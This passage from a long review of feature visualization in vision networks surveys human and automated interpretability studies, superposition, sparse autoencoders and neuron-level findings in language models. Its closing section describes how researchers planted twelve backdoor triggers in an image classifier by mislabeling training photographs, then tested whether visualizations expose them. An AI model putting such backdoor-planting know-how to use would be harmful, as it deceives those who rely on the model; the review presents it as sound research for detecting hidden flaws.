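The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the picture, with a uniform colour. A program tried the square in every position on each photograph and kept the two versions with the highest and lowest activation. Participants had to choose the version that activated the channel more.

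The study involved 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of five conditions. Each answered 18 main questions. The two lead researchers also answered all the questions, to estimate how well a motivated expert could do.

| References shown | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimized images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| Five dataset examples and four optimized images | 67% | 68% |
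| Dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference helped the crowdworkers a little, and about equally. The mixed condition, which is closest to what *Feature Visualization* recommends, helped no more than either kind of image alone. Blurring the photographs, which should have shown people where to look, did not help any further.

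The scores were also not far above what common-sense rules can achieve. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the version whose square hides the less varied area. Participants without references could have used rules like these to reach 60%. The two experts did only slightly better than the other participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The experts did best with dataset examples, but two people are too few to say much about a four-point gap.

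Zimmermann and colleagues also measured agreement among participants in the same condition, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.33 among people who had seen dataset examples, 0.28 among those who had seen no references, and 0.14 among those who had seen optimized images. The optimized images apparently led different people to different conclusions about the same unit, which is a problem for anyone who publishes such an image and expects readers to see what it means.

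The experiment is good evidence against a large advantage for optimized images, but it is an imprecise test of whether they isolate what makes a unit respond. A square that covers a dog's eye will often cover much of its face too, so someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes may do no better than someone who thinks it responds to whole faces. The researchers acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover what matters. A better test would remove only the eyes.

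Some questions were also hard because the two squares had similar effects. Accuracy tended to be higher when the effects differed more, and this relationship was much stronger for channels that follow a pooling step (a correlation of 0.49) than for the other channels tested.

### Nine networks and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the task of choosing between two photographs to test whether newer networks are easier to understand. They had some reason to expect this, because a larger network can have more units that each serve a single function, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

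The researchers tested nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of these responses passed the quality checks.

With dataset examples, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. They scored no higher on larger networks or on networks trained with more data. They scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer, the newest designs, than on InceptionV1, though most differences between networks were small enough to be due to chance.

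Optimized images were less helpful than dataset examples for every network on which the researchers tested both. They also tended to be less helpful for more accurate classifiers. The researchers did not test optimized images on the two vision transformers, because the available method added so much noise that it amounted to a random search.

Adversarial training made units easier to predict from optimized images. People predicted the behaviour of units in an adversarially trained, or robust, ResNet-50 significantly better than in an ordinary ResNet-50, and better than in any other network except InceptionV1. The recognizable images from robust networks are therefore more informative as well as better looking. Dataset examples were still far more helpful than optimized images for the robust network.

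Poor tuning of the images probably doesn't explain these results. The 2017 method used settings chosen for InceptionV1, so the researchers wrote a program that adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each unit. The program also ensured that the final images activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. The excitation claim was therefore true of every optimized image in the experiment, but people still made many wrong predictions from them.

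People who saw dataset examples were usually right more often when they felt confident, but with optimized images this was true for at most two networks.

All these scores come from an easy version of the task. Zimmermann and colleagues selected the 200 photographs, out of more than a million, that activated a unit most. They drew the reference photographs from the top 180 and the test photographs from the next 20. They did the same with the 200 photographs that activated the unit least. A person could do well on such questions and still know little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

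The researchers then made the task harder for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on 400 million captioned pictures. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating test photographs from around the 99th percentile, where about one photograph in a hundred, or thousands in total, activates the unit more. Scores with optimized images fell almost to chance. Scores with dataset examples also fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test optimized images.

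This would be unfair if units responded to one thing at their highest activations and another at moderate ones. The researchers checked for a separate cluster of very high activations and found a single smooth distribution, so they expected similar behaviour throughout. But a smooth distribution does not rule out a gradual change, like the DINOv3 feature's shift from tennis courts to tennis balls. If units do change this way, that is another reason not to predict their ordinary behaviour from their strongest-activating images.

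The results of the harder task therefore fit the theoretical objection better than the early scores did. The harder task also addresses the complaint that the first experiment was too easy. Borowski and colleagues had chosen extreme photographs to estimate the best that people could do, which made both dataset examples and optimized images look more helpful.

### What a correct choice measures

A person can also pass the two-choice test by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show monkeys and one of the test photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the answer, and the person can choose it without knowing what the unit responds to.

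Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. People should then have scored 50%, the chance level, but they scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from a vision transformer.

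These new baselines reverse the order of two of the networks. In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 scored about 83% and the vision transformer about 80%, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer is about 26 above its own.

Elimination may also have widened the gap between optimized images and photographs, if weakly activating photographs are easier to use than weakly activating optimized images. In Borowski's second group, the gap was 19 points when people saw nine strong and nine weak references, and 8 points when they saw a single strong one. The number of strong references also changed, so elimination may not be the reason the gap differed. But people still did better with photographs when they saw one strong reference and had no weak ones to use for elimination.

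A computer program can now take the test in place of people. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, use DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people. For each test photograph q, the program calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

Call the strongly activating test photograph q⁺ and the weakly activating one q⁻. The program estimates the probability of a correct choice as

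p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] / 0.16))

and averages p over 20 trials to get the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. (The paper's formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. With similarities between −1 and 1, that could never give a score above 0.66, whereas the paper reports scores of 0.99.)

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.2, Δ(q⁻) is −0.1, and p is 0.87.

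Across the units in the nine-network study, these scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores. Even a perfect measure would be expected to reach only about 0.82, because each human score comes from only about 30 answers. In a test on new data, the researchers used the measure to pick the units of two networks that should be easiest and hardest for people, and results from 236 crowdworkers confirmed the prediction. Without retuning, the measure also ranked the networks well when the references were optimized images, with a correlation of 0.95.

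The program only compares how pictures look and has no information about which part of a picture excites the unit. Since it predicts so well which units people find easy, people may be doing little more than matching by resemblance. That would help explain why people do better with dataset examples, because photographs usually resemble other photographs more than optimized images do. It would also fit the choice test that Görgün and colleagues ran alongside their ratings, in which VITAL, the method that copies the activations of real photographs, did best.

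A high score can also have little to do with what a network has learned. The researchers used dataset examples to calculate the score throughout the training of a ResNet-50. The score was above chance before training, apparently because many units with random weights respond to colour. It peaked after one pass through the training photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect units first learn simple patterns, which people find easy to recognize, and later replace them with more complicated ones.

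The same tendency appeared across 835 networks with more than 70 million units in total. More accurate networks had lower average scores, and InceptionV1 had the highest average. The researchers estimated that a study of this size with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

InceptionV1's first place matters for the rest of the evidence on optimized images, because most of that evidence comes from this network, whose units are the easiest to recognize from examples. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that training networks to raise the score might produce ones that score well but remain just as hard to understand.

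### Features that combine several units

People might predict poorly because of the units rather than the images. If a network spreads each pattern over many units, no picture of a single unit will be easy to interpret, and a sparse autoencoder might find better features to visualize.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested a related method that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of learned patterns. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, all of which used photographs as references. In the last two, they made it harder to answer by elimination by choosing weak references from the same categories as the strong ones.

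| Network | Single units | Learned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with the learned patterns each time, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. The advantage remained when Colin and colleagues matched the categories, though they suspect that matching only partly prevented people from answering by elimination.

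Sparse autoencoders show a less consistent benefit on the automated score. In one layer of InceptionV1, their features scored about the same as the original units, which averaged 0.91. In a ResNet-50 layer, their features scored 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the original units. The benefit may therefore depend on how hard the original units were to recognize.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants studied a sparse autoencoder feature from one of six vision transformers. They saw an optimized image made with MACO, nine dataset examples, and heat maps marking where the feature was active in those examples. Instead of choosing between two options, some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words.

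A click scored 50 if it landed on a point of average activation and 100 if it landed on the point of highest activation. In total, 377 people passed the quality checks. The median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size class, including DINOv2 and DINOv3. People can therefore often predict where a feature will be active, even when they have no wrong answer to rule out.

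DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least with one another. Yet people were more confident in these descriptions than in those they gave for any other model. Here the explanations were more plausible than accurate, and ranking the models by how well users said they understood the features would have given the wrong order.

This study cannot show whether the optimized image contributed anything, because every participant saw all three kinds of evidence. Colin and colleagues designed it to compare models. Comparing these participants with a second group that saw only the photographs and heat maps would have shown how much MACO's image added.

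### Experts with more time, and inputs missing from the data

People in these experiments used optimized images to answer questions in a few seconds, but researchers can also use the images to decide what to test next, as the curve detector researchers did. An image could be useful for this even if it led to several wrong ideas, as long as one survived testing. The results from experts don't show whether the images are useful in this way, because the experts answered the same quick questions as everyone else.

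To test this use, researchers could give one team optimized images and another team dataset examples, ask each to propose what a set of units responds to, and test every proposal. The useful measure would be the number of correct proposals each team made for a given amount of work. Optimized images might do better on that measure than in a quick test, but we can't infer that from the experiments above.

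The more serious gap is that the tests did not cover inputs missing from the dataset. All the test photographs came from ImageNet, where searching for dataset examples works best. If a unit responds strongly to an unusual texture or a combination of objects that never occurs in the dataset, no dataset example will show it, but activation maximization might. This matters most to people looking for inputs that could make a network fail unexpectedly.

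The objection is reasonable, but these experiments did not measure the possible advantage it describes. A prior that favours natural-looking images would also reduce any such advantage.

Researchers could test for the advantage with drawings like those in the curve detector study. They could show one group a unit's optimized images and another group its dataset examples, then ask both which of two drawings activates the unit more. Neither group could rely on matching one photograph to another. For the unit whose strongest photographs often contained clocks, one drawing might be a plain arc and the other a square clock face with hands and numbers. People who had seen only the photographs might choose the clock, while people who had seen the optimized images should choose the arc.

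## Whether one image can stand for one unit

An optimized image may leave out some of what a unit responds to, so people who read the image correctly may still predict the unit's behaviour poorly. A class unit for dogs, for example, should respond both to a close-up of a dog's face and to a whole dog seen from the side, but a single image may show only one of these views. *Feature Visualization* calls such views facets of what the unit detects.

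One InceptionV1 unit looked like a dog-head detector until more varied images suggested that it responded to fur. This is a mild case of a single image being misleading, because the word "fur" still described nearly everything that activated the unit.

Unit 55 in a later layer, mixed4e, is harder to describe because its varied images show cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took this unit as a sign that neurons may be the wrong parts of a network to visualize.

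### Making several images at once

To get varied images, *Feature Visualization* optimizes several together and adds a diversity term to the objective. One version uses the Gram matrix from style transfer. Let G_a be the Gram matrix of image a in some layer, written out as one long list of numbers. The term is then

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two images' lists, and it equals 1 if the lists' entries are in the same proportions. The program maximizes C along with the activation, which penalizes pairs of similar images.

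Two of the small pictures in the explanation of style transfer had Gram matrices with entries 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2, 0, 0, 2. Their similarity is 8/(√10 × √8), or 0.89. The sum counts each pair twice, so C is −1.79, compared with −2 for two pictures with identical matrices. Because the Gram matrix ignores position, moving the same dog's face to another corner barely raises C. The program has to change which channels are active together, for example by replacing the eyes with plain fur.

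The diversity term rewards any difference between the images, whether or not it matters to the unit, so unrelated eyes can appear. It can also divide a unit's facets unhelpfully. For example, one unit in the layer mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball. A viewer might want one image of soccer balls and another of tennis balls, but the formula doesn't favour that division.

A weaker facet can also remain hidden. Suppose cat faces raise a unit's activation to 10 and the fronts of cars raise it to 6. Four cat images have a total activation of 40, and replacing one with a car lowers the total to 36. The car will appear only if the added diversity is worth more than 4, which depends on how heavily the researcher weights the diversity term. Four varied images that show only cats are therefore limited evidence that the unit responds only to cats.

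Two earlier methods used photographs to find facets. Donglai Wei and colleagues recorded a network's activations over the whole training set, grouped similar ones into clusters, and optimized an image for the centre of each cluster. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for varied photographs that activate a unit and started separate optimizations from them. A run that starts from a photograph of a car is more likely to end at a peak that involves cars.

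*Feature Visualization* says that this second method had limited success, but that methods based on photographs can separate facets more naturally than the diversity term does. But these methods cannot start from a facet that no photograph contains. Part of the starting picture also often survives optimization, so a car in the final image may be left over from that picture.

### What lies below the maximum

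Even several images that strongly activate a unit reveal little about its moderate activations, as the theorems about maxima would suggest. One reason is that a moderate activation can arise in different ways. One photograph might excite the unit by 2 and not inhibit it at all, while another might excite it by 9 but also contain something that inhibits it by 7. The activation is 2 in both cases.

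Optimizing an image for a neuron's lowest activation can mislead a researcher who wants to find what inhibits it, as Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. The next layer receives a zero from the neuron whether its weighted sum is −1 or −50. Negative weights are useful because they cancel excitation that would otherwise activate the neuron by mistake, and an image of pure inhibition contains no such excitation.

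Images that inhibit a unit are also hard to interpret. In InceptionV1's first layer, a unit's strongest inhibitor is roughly its strongest exciter with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In late layers the two seem unrelated. Hamblin and colleagues showed people the photographs that most excited a feature and asked them to pick out another photograph that most inhibited it. People could learn to do this for the first layer but not for later ones.

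The researchers therefore studied images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call maximally tense. They ask, for example, what stops a banana feature from activating for a duck's bill. To find tense images, they estimate how much each activation hᵢ in an earlier layer contributes to the feature f:

sᵢ = hᵢ ∂f/∂hᵢ

Suppose a duck's bill contributes 6 to the banana feature through its yellow colour and 3 through its curve, while the feathers around it contribute −9. The contributions add up to 0, so the feature stays inactive even though the bill and feathers both affect it strongly. In real networks, the sum of such contributions closely tracked the scores of 20 random classes when the researchers started from most layers, but not from the pixels.

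For each tense photograph, they made two optimized images, one exaggerating what excited the feature and the other exaggerating what inhibited it. One of the units they tested was the curve detector unit 379. In some of its tense photographs, a curve in one place excited the unit while a curve with the opposite orientation elsewhere inhibited it. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, so a heat map could not separate them.

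For another unit in the same layer, unit 9, neither the strongest nor the weakest image could have shown how the unit responds to a mix of exciting and inhibiting patterns. Minimizing its activation produced broad, smooth patterns. Hamblin and colleagues then took the 10,000 photographs, out of 100,000, that influenced the unit most and mapped them by how they influenced it. The map suggested that inhibition from the smooth patterns keeps the unit's activation moderate when a picture also contains patterns that excite it.

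The method worked less well in deep layers. Hamblin and colleagues found the tensest photographs for 20 random units in each layer. These photographs differed from unit to unit in the early layers, but many units in the deep layers shared the same ones, even though the photographs that activated each unit most were still nearly all different. It would be surprising if so many unrelated units needed to carefully suppress the same photograph. The researchers suspect that much of this excitation and inhibition is a by-product of superposition.

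### Superposition and the move away from single units

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Here is an invented layer that represents three features with two neurons:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 |
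| Cat and boat | 1 | 1 |

Neurons in the next layer can still tell the three objects apart:

cat = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

boat = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

A picture of a car gives 0 for cat, 0 for boat and 0.4 for car, which is correct. A picture of both a cat and a boat gives 0 for cat, 0 for boat and 1 for car, which is wrong. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

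It also explains the tense images. A car sends 0.7 and −0.7 to the cat neuron, although that neuron has nothing to do with cars. Hamblin and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks they trained to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer hidden neurons, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and these effects cancelled.

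Neuron 1 in the table is polysemantic. Its optimized image would show a cat, and a set of varied images might add a car. These images would accurately show what excites the neuron, but looking for something that cats and cars have in common would be a waste of time. The remedy would be to visualize combinations of neurons instead.

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualized combinations of neurons. They treated each combination as a direction in the space of a layer's possible activations, and maximized the weighted sum of those neurons' activations. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. Even random directions often seemed meaningful, though less often than single neurons did. A clear picture is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction that produced it.

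A sparse autoencoder chooses the directions by learning them from the layer's activations. If a is the list of activations, a simple version computes

f = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Vf + c

and adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The list f contains the features and is usually much longer than a. The first term of the objective makes the reconstruction â accurate, the second keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance. In practice the program also limits the size of the columns of V, so that it cannot reduce the second term just by rescaling. In the invented layer, the autoencoder could describe a car as 1 of a car feature or as 0.7 of a cat plus 0.7 of a boat. The feature values add up to 1 with the car feature and 1.4 with the other two, so the autoencoder would use the car feature to keep the second term smaller. A researcher can then maximize fᵢ instead of a neuron's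 activation.

Researchers who study vision models now often make their pictures this way, as Gorton did with InceptionV1 and Zhou and colleagues with DINOv3. Gorton also found that autoencoders can split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. But the automated interpretability scores showed that the improvement is uneven.

Some of the earlier difficulties also apply to features. In the invented layer, a cat next to a boat activates the car combination more strongly than a car does, so an optimized image of the car feature might show a cat and a boat. Photographs can also mislead, especially in early layers, where a feature takes its input from only a small patch of the image. Someone shown nine whole street scenes may never notice the bit of kerb they share. Hamblin and colleagues avoided this by cropping photographs to the area the curve detector receives input from.

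### The case that researchers misread the mixed units

Nick Cammarata, who labelled the photographs for the curve detector study, now thinks the move away from neurons was based largely on a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the classic mixed units, partly because their tools were weak. He counts himself among them, as a co-author of *Zoom In*.

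Cammarata's main example is unit 55, the one for cats, foxes and cars. He concludes that the unit detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on his essay. A fox's pointed face, a flame, the front of a car and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels reduce its activation.

On this account, the old optimized images were misleading. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that activation maximization tends to add whiskers and fur, so viewers thought the unit detected animals. Cammarata's team changed the constraints to keep the optimization close to activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what inhibited the unit as well as what excited it.

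The flames and fireboats are useful evidence because neither "cat" nor "car" would predict them. But V shapes are common, so someone who knows that they activate the unit could find one in many photographs. The round shapes are weaker evidence, because Hamblin and colleagues found that in later layers the strongest inhibitors often have no visible relationship to what excites a unit.

Cammarata also revisits the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. He reports that his team traced the signals, switched off parts of the circuit and concluded that the neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides. The neurons' optimized images had shown only dogs because the search kept settling on local maxima that involve dogs. Superposition would also require later neurons to recover the car feature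 from the combination, and he says that none do. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires.

His most striking result concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same training data and model size. If other people agree with his readings, this is strong evidence that messy late layers are avoidable. The old architecture still produces them when he retrains it, so the result doesn't apply to the original network.

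高 explains a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that responds to one thing gradually comes to respond to related things. In his example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow objects, to round objects, to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary. Even if this explanation is right, a single image that maximizes the activation would describe such a neuron poorly.

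Cammarata's team tested the idea by shrinking the layer that contains the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. According to 高, all ten neurons were interpretable but broader than the originals, whereas under superposition one might expect each to mix unrelated things. One responded to curves and rings, replacing the ten separate curve detectors, and two responded to round shapes.

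That result counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always produces arbitrary mixtures. But superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and curves and edges occur in most photographs, so theorists already expected less superposition in early layers. Cammarata's other experiment is more relevant to deep layers. He trained his improved network at sizes spanning a factor of 300 and found it broadly legible at every size. In the smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

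Cammarata's results seem to conflict with the experiments on volunteers. 高 quotes him as saying that better models are easier to interpret, and reports that over 99% of last-layer neurons are readable in ConvNeXt, a modern design. Yet Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt than on InceptionV1, and that more accurate networks had lower automated scores. They could both be right, because a unit can be easy to describe even when the images that activate it don't look alike. A flame and a fox's face look very different overall, so a unit for V shapes would score badly in a test that relies on resemblance. Cammarata may also be more willing than a volunteer to accept a loose description.

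### Evidence from language models

Two studies from November 2026 support parts of this argument, although both concern language models, where there are no optimized images to compare. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If the same were true of vision models, it would matter less that optimized images omit weak activations.

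They also found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the others, but some are "genuinely polysemantic". Using a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this a fairly easy test. The researchers could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. This resembles activation maximization but starts from an explanation.

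inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the figure for weak activations came from a single model. Across 23 models, larger ones could manage with a smaller share of their neurons at each step, but they needed a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if one picture or sentence can describe each neuron, a person may need thousands of them to explain one output.

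In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases.

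This suggests that an accurate optimized image might also mislead because it shows only what activates a unit, and the unit may look mixed until someone checks what later layers do with its output. However, the 1% figure does not mean that each neuron adds only one concept, since a neuron could add unrelated concepts in different contexts without ever adding both at once.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects superposition in the shared channel that carries information between a language model's layers, but not in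 the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. InceptionV1 has no such channel, so her argument does not settle whether it uses superposition.

### What would decide between the accounts

Finding more neurons that respond to several things would not show whether the network uses superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, neurons can respond this way without superposition. For example, a layer might have enough neurons for all its features but spread each feature over several of them.

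Researchers could test whether unit 55 responds to a V shape or to the objects themselves. They could draw V shapes of many sizes on plain backgrounds, as the curve detector researchers did with curves, and edit photographs of cats and cars to remove the V while keeping the animal or vehicle recognizable. If Cammarata is right, the drawings should activate the unit and the edited photographs should not. If the unit responds to cats and cars separately, the edited photographs should still activate it. The researchers would need to define a V in advance, or Cammarata's reading could be adjusted to fit any result.

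A second test is to check how the next layer uses unit 55. In the invented layer, the cat neuron subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 so that it doesn't respond to cars. If InceptionV1 uses superposition, some later units should combine unit 55 with other units in a similar way, and switching off those other units should make the later units confuse cats with cars. If unit 55 detects a shape instead, later units should use its output as evidence of that shape in both cats and cars.

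Researchers could also train the same architecture many times from different random weights. Cammarata describes superposition as a kind of folding that a network could do in many almost equally good ways. If so, cats would share a neuron with cars in one network and with something else in the next. If cats and cars kept sharing a neuron, along with foxes and flames, that would suggest they have a property in common, though networks might also consistently combine things because they rarely appear in the same photograph.

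The two accounts have nearly opposite implications for the old images of mixed units. If superposition is right, the picture of cats, foxes and cars is a good record of what excites unit 55, and the mistake was expecting one neuron to have one meaning. If Cammarata is right, the neuron was sensible to study, but experts misread it for years because its images filled a V with cats' faces. His new images come from a method that favours the activations of real photographs, so a clear V in one of them needs the same independent checks as the cats did.

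## Tests with a known answer: planted flaws and recorded neurons

Every test photograph in the experiments with volunteers came from ImageNet, so the results could not show whether optimized images reveal inputs that a dataset lacks. Researchers can test this by planting a flaw in a classifier, so that they know the right answer, and asking people to find it from the optimized images. As another independent check, neuroscientists optimize an image on a computer model of an animal's visual neurons, show it to the animal, and record whether the real neurons respond as the model predicted.

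### Twelve hidden triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 flaws, called trojans, in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong label when a certain trigger appears in the picture. To plant them, the researchers gave a small number of the photographs wrong labels, then trained the network for two more passes through the full set. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

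They used four triggers of each kind:

- patches, which are small pictures pasted onto a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog"
- styles, which they applied to the whole photograph by style transfer, such as an elephant-skin style that made it answer "ice cream"
- ordinary objects that already appeared in some photographs, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada"

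They then used nine methods to make images that might reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

Two of the methods maximized the score of the wrong class and differed only in how the computer stored the picture, which researchers call the image parameterization. One stored it as waves, as the 2017 recipe does. The other used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour:

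colour(u, v) = g_θ(u, v)

The program adjusts the weights θ instead of the pixels. Neighbouring points have similar coordinates, so these pictures tend to have smooth shapes and clean outlines.

Two more methods visualized inner neurons, one again using waves and the other a CPPN. The researchers chose the neurons by doubling each activation in the second-to-last layer and keeping the ten whose doubling raised the wrong class's score most.

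The most successful single method came from research on adversarial patterns. An image generator G turns a code y into a patch, and the program pastes the patch into many photographs. Leaving out the regularizers, it looks for

y* = arg max E[log pₖ(x with G(y) pasted in)]

where pₖ is the probability of the wrong label and E is the average over photographs x.

The table shows how many people picked the right trigger, averaged over each kind.

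| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class unit, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Class unit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Inner neurons, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patches from a generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Combining all nine methods was not significantly better than using the best one.

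### What the gap between parameterizations implies

Both sets of class images came from the same unit in the same network, so differences in the network can't account for one set scoring 37% and the other no better than guessing. For the bullfrog unit, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji from the CPPN images, but only 12% did from the wave images. Someone who had only the wave images could have concluded that the unit doesn't respond to emojis. The absence of a feature from an optimized image is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to that feature.

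The CPPN was not reliably better either. Only 1% of people found the strawberry patch from its images, and nobody found the elephant skin. If 100 people guessed at random among eight options, the probability of all of them being wrong would be (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million. The images must have led people to choose other options, so for the elephant skin they were worse than no images.

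A CPPN's clean outlines may suit an emoji, although 12 triggers are too few to test this. Someone looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know what it looks like, so they can't choose the parameterization that would draw it best.

An image that misses the trigger can still be accurate, because the bullfrog unit also responds to bullfrogs. A picture of a frog would satisfy the excitation claim and perhaps the reading claim too. The benchmark tests prediction, specifically whether people can learn from the images that a photograph containing an emoji will be labeled "bullfrog". This is the problem of facets again, except that the researchers know which facet is missing.

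The poor score for waves may be partly due to the choice of network. Researchers developed the 2017 recipe on InceptionV1, and it had also done badly on ResNet50 in the comparison with VITAL. The result is therefore weak evidence about wave images of InceptionV1.

Casper and colleagues also ran the test on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and the two parameterizations came out in the opposite order. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was 21% for the wave images of class units and 12% for the CPPN images. But two triggers, the clownfish and the sandwich, account for about two thirds of the score for waves. CLIP also gave the sandwich high confidence with several other methods, so it may just have been biased toward that option.

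### Inner neurons and styles

Among the CPPN versions, images of inner neurons did worse than images of the class unit. Both wave versions were at chance, so they can't be used for this comparison. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognizes a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that images of single neurons also show much that is unrelated to the trigger. If so, someone can understand several neurons correctly and still miss how the network uses them.

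No method reliably revealed the four style triggers. The best single result was 45%, for a jellybean style. People found the ordinary objects far more often, even though the styles were stronger triggers. The styles changed the label in 82–100% of the photographs tested, and the objects did so in only 31–43%. A style may be harder for an optimizer to reproduce or for a person to match because it is spread over the whole picture and has no outline to recognize.

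Optimized images could still reveal a trigger without starting from an image that contained it, which saliency maps could not do. Even when the researchers gave 16 saliency methods images containing a patch trigger, most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking where the patch was.

The study did not compare optimized images with dataset examples. Dataset examples might have worked well for the object triggers, because anyone looking through the photographs the network labelled "cicada" could have noticed the forks. The smiley emoji is a better example of a flaw that ordinary photographs would not reveal.

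Casper and colleagues also point out that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find. People in the study also chose from eight options, whereas an engineer looking for a real flaw has no such list to choose from.

### The 2024 competition

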